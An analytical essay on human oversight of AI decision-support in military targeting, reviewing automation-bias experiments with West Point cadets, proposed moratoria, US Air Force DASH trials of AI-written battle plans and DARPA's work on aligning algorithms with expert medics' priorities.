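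Another invented example shows why someone who reviews one file at a time cannot do this job. Suppose a program nominates 600 buildings, 30 of them wrongly. An engineer lowers the score threshold for nomination, which adds 400 buildings, 80 of them wrong. The list now has 1,000 buildings and 110 errors, and the ten reviewers have 14.4 minutes for each building instead of 24. If they catch 80 per cent of the errors in both cases, the number they miss rises from 6 to 22. With less time, they may well miss more. An analyst who opens file 700 sees one building and its score, and cannot tell that the engineer lowered the threshold.

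Ezekannagha proposes that standing procedures specify who may change the weaponeering rules, the settings for collateral damage estimates, the no-strike lists and the limits from the rules of engagement. Units would also check their databases and assumptions on a fixed schedule, with a named person responsible at each level of command. They can usually do this work when no target is about to move, and correcting one outdated dataset may prevent hundreds of bad target nominations.

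Approval at this stage has to lapse when the system or its use changes. Assaad and Dorsey call one version of this problem "intention creep". They cite Project Maven, a video-analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting. A legal review of its use for video analysis would not cover its use for targeting. The ICRC wants developers to retest a system after such changes, and armed forces to be able to suspend it when they find a problem.

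The reviewer on duty has to check the target even if a panel has already approved the system's settings and database, because the target may have changed since then. For example, a panel may approve an accurate database in March, and a family may move into one of the buildings in April.

### Can an approval be a formality?

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that human approval can become a "nominal input" when software moves from presenting information to producing target profiles. Her article on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, explains that whether a person is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing at that moment, whereas a program selects features that correlate with those of other targets. The operator therefore receives a finished profile without the context needed to judge it.

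*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) draws on reported Israeli practice to argue that using AI to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Assaad and Dorsey add that systems such as Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal legal review of new weapons. They argue that the problem lies mainly in how forces use such systems, especially in the volume of targets.

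By the Israeli military's account, reported in an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the military uses these systems only to gather intelligence early in a target's life cycle. Other people then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. If that happens, the profile is only a lead, and Villar is wrong to assume that the operator has no other information. But this meets Villar's objection only if the corroboration comes from a new source rather than a second look at the same profile.

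In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), US Army lieutenant colonel Matthew Fecteau rejects the claim that forces approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He argues from American doctrine that analysts verify intelligence, legal teams review it, and the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, makes commanders the final approval authority.

Doctrine shows that approval is supposed to come at the end of a longer process, but not how well people carry out that process on a busy day. The 2018 US joint doctrine also makes one of the checks, vetting by intelligence agencies, optional. Fecteau concedes that reviewers may increasingly validate a model's logic instead of challenging it, and says that people had validated the strike on the school in Minab.

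Procurement rules also leave a gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting program. It rated their support for human oversight as partial, because they do not turn general commitments into a required document or a standard test for approval. A program could therefore be fielded without documented limits on its use or a technical means of overriding it. The study analyzed policy and does not show that this has happened with any real program.

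### Should use stop until the conditions are met?

Human Rights Watch wants states to declare a moratorium now on every use of AI, including generative models, "as the basis for targeting decisions". To lift it, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in ways that infringe human rights, and keep systems under meaningful human control at a speed and scale that users can manage. They would also have to ensure that decisions about the use of force are deliberate and informed, and that systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

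The case for stopping first is largely about testing. Commanders have a duty to anticipate the effects of an attack, and Human Rights Watch argues that they cannot do so with systems that armed forces field before anyone understands how they behave. Withdrawing a system after it fails does not help the people it has already harmed.

A moratorium could also lead to deaths if it removed tools that protect civilians. The ICRC, which shares many of these concerns, says that careful use of AI may help forces comply with the law, for example by tracking civilian populations or recognising protective emblems. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir tool that scans unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. Targeting staff would struggle to search so much material by hand in the time they have. But this was a product demonstration,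 which cannot show whether the tool reduces casualties in war.

A program that only warns of civilians could arguably continue under the moratorium, because it gives people a reason not to attack. The same program becomes more dangerous if officers treat the lack of a warning as proof that a building is empty. States would have to define "as the basis for" clearly enough to show which of these uses the moratorium covers.

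The ICRC proposes a narrower restriction than a moratorium. Forces would first ask whether they should use AI for a task, then limit it to tasks and settings for which they had rigorously tested and reviewed it. This would keep some useful tools, but it relies on the forces that want a system to judge whether it is ready. A moratorium requires those forces to prove that the system is ready before they use it.

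### Lessons from autonomous weapons

Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and Blanchard and Bruun find that some of that work also applies to decision support. Both technologies raise the question of how far people may rely on machines to meet their legal duties, and both need clear chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harm. Both can also shift decisions about types of target to the design stage.

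An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may attack at once, whereas a decision support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore include limits on where and how long they operate and a switch to stop them. A stop switch is little use to an officer who has no reason to doubt a recommendation, so Blanchard and Bruun focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. Decision support is also used throughout the targeting cycle, and it is less clear whether the duty to review new weapons covers it.

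Villar objects that autonomous weapons and decision support can undermine human judgement equally. People using an autonomous weapon make a general judgement in advance and cannot foresee every situation, while people using decision support judge a particular target but may see only the software's interpretation of it. Blanchard and Bruun themselves accept that the line between the two can blur. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own. If an operator passively approves every recommendation, decision support can in practice become an autonomous weapon.

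Even so, the two problems may need different remedies. Switching a Patriot to manual mode restores a human decision, but an operator who already approves everything needs better information, more time or fewer targets. A headquarters could limit how many nominations its software sends to each reviewer in an hour, much as the ICRC wants to limit the number of engagements an autonomous weapon can undertake.

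## Experiments on how people respond to right and wrong machine advice

Limiting the number of targets sent to each reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. People sometimes reject good recommendations and sometimes accept bad ones, and both errors have cost lives. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people, involved the opposite error. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors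 in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

Researchers cannot tell from accidents how common each error is, because nobody counts the times people handled the advice well. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can choose when to give wrong advice.

### The aircraft identification test

Horowitz and Kahn ran such a test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. They then had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

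After most answers, a "team member" gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The instructions described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as having either "undergone extensive testing and training" or not yet finished it. The advice was right or wrong at random. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

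Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, their estimated chance of switching varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured from knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident.

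A person who switches may be correcting a mistake, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both of the quiz questions on AI fully correctly. More tellingly, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

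### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

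The researchers measured bias using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. By the paper's count, the two groups rejected right advice in similar shares of trials, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. A second analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. It estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

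Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when told it had not. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 per cent for AI, 6.1 per cent for a human). Among the civilians, neither description had a significant effect. The absolute rates may be unreliable, because the paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text.

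Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that cadets match their trust to evidence of reliability. This is sensible when claims about testing are true. In the experiment, the claim carried no information, because well-tested and half-tested advisers were equally likely to be wrong. A supplier could mislead an officer with the same habit by overstating its testing, or by having tested the product in a different climate.

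### What the percentages count

Most of the difference between the raw figure of 3.9 per cent and the adjusted figure of 8.3 per cent comes from the denominators. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper reports 516, which is close to the number expected if it counted all of these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was wrong in only about half of them, and 20 errors in 258 trials is 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0 per cent. Both results are close to the adjusted rates, which are therefore the better guide to how often people follow wrong advice.

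A more serious problem is that the figures for rejected advice seem to include people who agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it, and a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer did not switch. They report that they tested for automation bias using cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but a sample restricted to those cases would be far smaller than 516.

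Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many people already agreed with the AI. That number can be roughly estimated by assuming that half the advice was right and that people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, which averaged 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
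| Trials with right advice (assumed half) | 258 | 796 |
| Counted as rejecting right advice (reported) | 229 | 718 |
| Of these, already had the right answer (estimated) | 199 | 414 |
| Had the wrong answer and kept it (estimated) | 30 | 304 |
| Share of wrong first answers kept despite right advice (estimated) | 51% | 80% |

On these assumptions, cadets were much better than civilians at accepting a correction, which contradicts the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse. But the estimate depends heavily on how often the cadets' first answers were right. If they were right 70 per cent of the time, the 51 per cent becomes 62 per cent, and if they were right 85 per cent of the time, it becomes 26 per cent. So the published counts cannot support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, or its suggestion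 that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not affect their aversion. The researchers could settle the matter by publishing each person's first answer alongside the advice.

### How far the West Point result reaches

The finding on wrong advice still holds after this check, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. Their regression offers little support for the AI part of the explanation, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for a person's group.

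Differences in skill or effort may explain part of the gap. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who cannot tell what the aircraft is has little reason to resist a suggestion. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill or effort. The groups also differ in nationality, since all the cadets attended an American academy and the civilians came from nine countries.

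The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but the second depends on what people think of AI, and those opinions may have changed.

The adviser in this test was also poor. It was right about half the time, while cadets in practice were right about three quarters of the time, so a cadet who ignored it would have done well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may therefore be too low for a fielded system that is usually right and that its users have come to trust.

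Participants had no chance to act without advice, so the test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine raised no alert. In targeting, for example, the software might fail to flag a family, and nobody would then look for them.

The task took seconds and had an answer printed in a guide, whereas deciding whether a building is a barracks can take hours and may have no certain answer even afterwards. The participants were cadets with an average age of 22, who do not make that decision. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but thinks it shows what training could achieve.

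### Targeting displays and simulated killing

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, was a much larger and more realistic study. It tested a detailed replica of a decision support system for targeting in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security specialist Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations".

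This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting system. They may have been right to hold back, depending on whether the recommendations were sound. The law of armed conflict also calls for extra caution when many civilians might die. And people in a study know their decisions are being examined, whereas an analyst several nights into a campaign may be thinking mainly about the queue of targets.

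*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments that found the opposite tendency. Participants identified people in a simulation as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. This feedback cut their accuracy by about 20 per cent in both experiments. According to the reconstruction above, random advice lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points among the young civilians in the aircraft test, and did not clearly lower it among the cadets.

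Participants were less willing to change a judgement from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, so the robot's advice was less likely to persuade them to kill than not to kill. They were also more likely to change their minds when their first answer was wrong, which gave them some protection against bad advice. That protection depends on people first forming their own view, which an analyst who opens a finished target file may not have done.

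None of these experiments tested advice from a chatbot, although Defense One described the cadets as less likely to trust one. The US Army's Command and General Staff College has tried language models in staff wargaming. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents that trial as a way to make the analysis faster, deeper and more rigorous. Measuring automation bias would require a different test, such as planting a false assumption in the model's output and recording which staffs noticed it.

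### What officers say they trust

Surveys of senior officers have instead examined what kind of AI they would be willing to work with. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for the highest ranks. In *Trust but Verify*, a shorter account published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the group as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

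The survey was a conjoint experiment, a method that varies several features at once to find out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war. The descriptions varied nine features at random: the platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian casualties, friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1.

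Civilian harm had by far the largest effect on trust. Average trust fell to 0.47, just below the neutral midpoint, at the highest level of civilian casualties, and the statistical model estimated a drop of 0.31 from the lowest level. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and officers particularly distrusted full autonomy in strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none. Neither the platform nor adoption by China or Russia made a significant difference. The survey did not vary whether the AI shared the officer's priorities, which may also affect trust.

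Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making. But the officers read about a technology with a platform, a precision level and a casualty count, which sounds more like a weapon than a planning tool. The shorter article presents the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over between the two settings and invites researchers who disagree to test this. The survey also gave officers no advice, right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a sceptical officer would catch a mistake.

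Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict whether they use it. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Henschke and the philosopher Robert Sparrow discuss research by Lushenko and Sparrow. Lushenko says military culture has taught senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust, because their leaders describe AI as decisive. Such an officer might privately doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway. This would look like automation bias in the approval log, but the officer would need the authority to refuse without penalty rather than training in statistics.

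In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. But the West Point cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, whereas the matched civilians were more likely to agree, by 27 points. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow question the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Sparrow adds in the podcast that growing up with a technology can make people less critical of it than they should be.

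### Ways to reduce automation bias

Making people decide before they see the machine's answer is a well-supported remedy for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, summarises research on people and reports that this step reduces over-reliance. The aircraft test already included it, since everyone gave an answer first and the screen reminded them of it before their final choice. Error rates could well be higher, then, in a headquarters where analysts see the recommendation first.

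In targeting, an analyst could record what a building appears to be from recent imagery before the software reveals its label. In the earlier example of ten reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, spending two minutes on this for every target would take 2,000 of the 14,400 person-minutes available, or about a seventh. A force could limit this step to targets near civilians, but it would then rely on the software or its database to identify them.

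According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "military vehicles at the north gate, 09:40 today", with a link to the image, gives a reviewer something to check. An explanation such as "pattern of activity consistent with a command post" mostly gives the reviewer a reason to agree. In the Israeli experiment, explanations made soldiers less averse to the AI, which is an improvement when the AI is right. But a display that raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike makes the system more persuasive without helping users tell them apart.

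Confidence scores have a similar weakness. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that showing people a model's confidence helped them match their trust to its actual performance, but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. A reviewer may understand that a building's label is 70 per cent likely to be right and still have no way to tell whether it is wrong.

People most often take the West Point study as support for training, but it tests that remedy least directly because every cadet had been through the academy. A proper test would randomly assign some serving analysts to a course on the system's failures, then compare how analysts with and without the course handled right and wrong recommendations. Adam Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, suggests that such a course could build on how armed forces already teach military law and ethics, including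 when to question an order.

The effects of any course may fade once people return to a system that is nearly always right. An analyst who sees one bad recommendation in 200 gets little practice at spotting errors. The exercises with planted errors described earlier would provide some practice, but they also have to include sound recommendations that look doubtful, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

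## Air Force trials of AI-written battle plans

The US Air Force has published some figures on how often AI planning software makes errors that a human reviewer would have to catch. They come from a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software companies and a team of military programmers built AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews then tried the tools in a simulated battle. The aim is software that drafts plans for human commanders but does not issue orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

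The Air Force's Transformational Model divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each of the three trials in 2025 covered one of these decisions.

| Trial | Decision | Teams building tools | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions towards a target or friendly unit are possible, permitted and desirable | Four companies, one military team | US, Canadian |
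| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon best suits a target | Six companies, one military team | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which sequence of actions, with what support, would achieve the commander's intent | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian, British |

### Faster decisions in the first trial

Crews in DASH 1 worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Crews made decisions seven times faster on average with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the software's errors were "on par with human error" after a week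 of coding.

The unassisted run came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools. If "on par" refers to the error rate, three times as many valid solutions would come with about three times as many wrong ones.

### Weapons for the wrong weather

For DASH 2, developers watched crews match weapons to targets unaided, then had two weeks to write software for the job. They tested it in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside battle managers who told them what to fix. The tools gave each crew a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The choices included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft.

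Space Force Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while crews took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and put the difference at 400 times. But Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, and an airman who took part said the unaided process took about ten minutes. Ohlund also reported a thirty-fold increase in the number of solutions, whereas Claude's figures imply a little over three-fold. They may have been describing different tools or counting different things. The software was much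 faster in all the accounts, but they don't support a precise figure.

Accounts of the software's accuracy also differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes it as on par with human performance. The article also reports that about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

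In one error Claude described, the AI proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide a target's heat from the sensor. Such a plan could have a suitable aircraft, enough range and the right warhead, and still fail. As Breaking Defense points out, subtle errors like this are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks.

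Both accounts can be true if the crews also made many mistakes. The Air Force did not publish a human error rate for DASH 2, but the one it published for the next trial was high.

### The 97 per cent tool

In DASH 3, people and software tools each produced whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might need a route, refuelling aircraft, cyber support and a way to suppress enemy air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

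The comparison sets typical human performance against the best of several software tools. The top score in a test tends to exaggerate how good the winning tool is. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each produces valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges check 20 plans from each. The highest score would average about 91 per cent through luck alone. It would be fairer to compare the typical tool with the typical crew, or the best tool with the best crew, but the Air Force published neither comparison.

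However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If all seven tools had a true rate of 48 per cent, the same as the crews, the highest of their scores would average only about 63 per cent. At least one tool was therefore probably better than the crews at this task, under the trial's conditions.

Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the experiment's organisers deliberately took crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. Crews had an hour to solve problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the crews and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The crews often forgot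 or misremembered these details.

The best tool also had a lot of human help. Its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the program. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of it whenever a base closed or a new weapon arrived.

The result is relevant to a large war, which could well present tired crews with unfamiliar problems. But 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how often experienced planners produce valid plans in their usual work, using classified systems and real performance data they know. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

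### What a valid plan can still get wrong

The Air Force judged the plans itself and has published little about how. Its accounts omit the number of plans, the scoring rules, the other tools' scores, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, and how often two judges agreed. The tools used weapons tables that held unclassified approximations of real data. If the judges relied on the same tables, a program could score well by following them exactly, even where the figures were wrong.

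DASH 3 did not fully test the weakness that weather had exposed in DASH 2. Because of limits in the simulation, people added airfield closures and delays by hand, known as "white carding". Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* cites Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the trials, as saying that it was a key focus. Either way, the 97 per cent figure does not show that the tools would now avoid sending a heat-seeking weapon into cloud.

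Ohlund also said the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. This is encouraging, though the team may have missed some. Limiting a language model to a short set of verified documents also makes it less likely to fabricate information. A fielded system would have to draw on far more material, some of it contradictory or out of date.

Validity also covers only part of what a commander has to decide. According to Ohlund, the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. The published results do not mention civilian harm, although DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things battle managers consider when choosing a weapon. A feasible plan could therefore count as valid and still break the proportionality rule. A valid plan could also be worse than one the software ranked lower.

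### Checking hundreds of options

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and a person reading them all as they arrived would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be faulty. At the same error rate, a crew that wrote three options would get about one wrong.

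In practice, a crew would look at the first few options on the list, so the most useful figure for oversight would be how often the top-ranked options are valid. The Air Force has not published that figure. A tool that produces many bad options could still be safe to use if its scoring reliably put them at the bottom.

Faster software could improve human review. If software produces ten options in eight seconds and the crew still takes 16 minutes, the crew can spend about 95 seconds checking each option, or about five minutes on each of the best three. But commanders may prefer to use the time to carry out more attacks. Ohlund told the U.S. Department of War that this volume of output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously".

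The tools also suggested options that crews would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that a reconnaissance aircraft was the natural choice for investigating something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Mucheberger also admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Reviewers may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that add most to their knowledge.

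Reviewing AI-written plans is difficult even when the tool is very accurate. At 97 per cent validity, about three plans in 100 are faulty. A reviewer who caught half of those and wrongly rejected a tenth of the sound plans would stop one or two bad plans and about ten good ones. A commander who saw only the delays might conclude that review was a waste of time. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, so crews who struggled to produce valid plans might still be good at spotting faulty ones, but the published results do not show how often they spotted them.

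Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools as a starting point. She called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions". A crew that sees a plan this way will probably look for what is missing. Ohlund described a more distant role for the human to SIGNAL Media, in which the computer makes, sorts and orders all the recommendations and the person will "just make some final decisions". Finney said a human would always be the final decision-maker, but that decisions were growing in number and arriving faster.

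### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH (the "M" stands for "Multi-Decision"). It joined the tasks from the three earlier trials. One program recommended actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third built the full plan. Each simulation combined tools from three teams. Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force crews and helped evaluate the software.

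In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had improved the tools during that week. Henley reports that the plans increased in number and quality during the second week, but gives no figures for their validity. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed faster decisions and more options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

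Validity matters more when tools work in sequence, because mistakes carry forward. If three programs are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 91 per cent of the final plans will be free of error. That figure falls to 73 per cent if each program is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 34 per cent if each is right 70 per cent of the time. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can carry out. Under the same assumptions, 13 programs that were each right 97 per cent of the time would produce an error-free plan about two times in three.

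The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the task as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Researchers compared runs with and without the AI tools and collected data on the crews' workload, which could help show whether people had enough capacity left to check the output. Henley's fuller account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed, validity or workload.

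This trial did add a harder kind of problem, as the rules of engagement changed while crews were working and Ohlund said the scenarios made them weigh trade-offs where "there is no perfect answer". A judge can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether the target is worth the risk to the crew. Scoring an AI on that kind of question requires deciding whose judgement it should match.

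## Matching an AI's trade-offs to those of a trusted expert

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, has a programme on this problem called In the Moment. It studies battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, because experienced medics disagree about hard cases and there are no agreed right answers. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) compares the approach to medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so engineers check whether a program's line falls within the range of the experts' lines. In the Moment applies the same check to an algorithm's decisions.

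Matt Turek, the programme's manager, argues that "one-size-fits-all risk values won't work" in combat because the situation and the commander's intent change quickly. By contrast, he says, engineers can decide in advance how much risk a self-driving car should take because the rules of the road don't change. With adjustable priorities, a force could tune the same software to match a cautious commander for one operation and a bolder one for the next, or to give a junior medic advice in line with a trusted senior's priorities.

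Turek (2024), *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Turek expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and ones that people could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a software company that builds some of the programme's AI decision-makers. Such delegation goes well beyond decision support, but the same tuning could shape software that only makes recommendations.

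### From hard questions to an alignment score

Researchers first have to measure a medic's priorities. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes short triage scenarios that each force a choice designed to reveal one attribute. A medic who cares most about the number of lives saved might treat several moderately injured patients instead of one severely injured patient. Nobody follows such a preference every time, so the researchers record a spread of answers instead of a single number. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

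The next step is to make a language model match a target profile. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this by describing an attribute in the prompt and telling the model to show a high or low level of it. They tested four small open models on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. In one scenario, an ambulance crew with room for one patient has already loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. A model told to value continuing care highly should keep the robber, while one told to give it little weight should take the clerk instead.

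The best model, Llama 2 13B, initially matched high and low targets about half the time. With the instructions and several answers pooled for each question, it matched 83 per cent of high targets and 86 per cent of low ones. Falcon 7B barely improved. The researchers wrote the options to make the intended match obvious, so these figures measure how well a model follows a description, not whether its choices were good. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses the same six attributes, calls the high and low settings "target biases".

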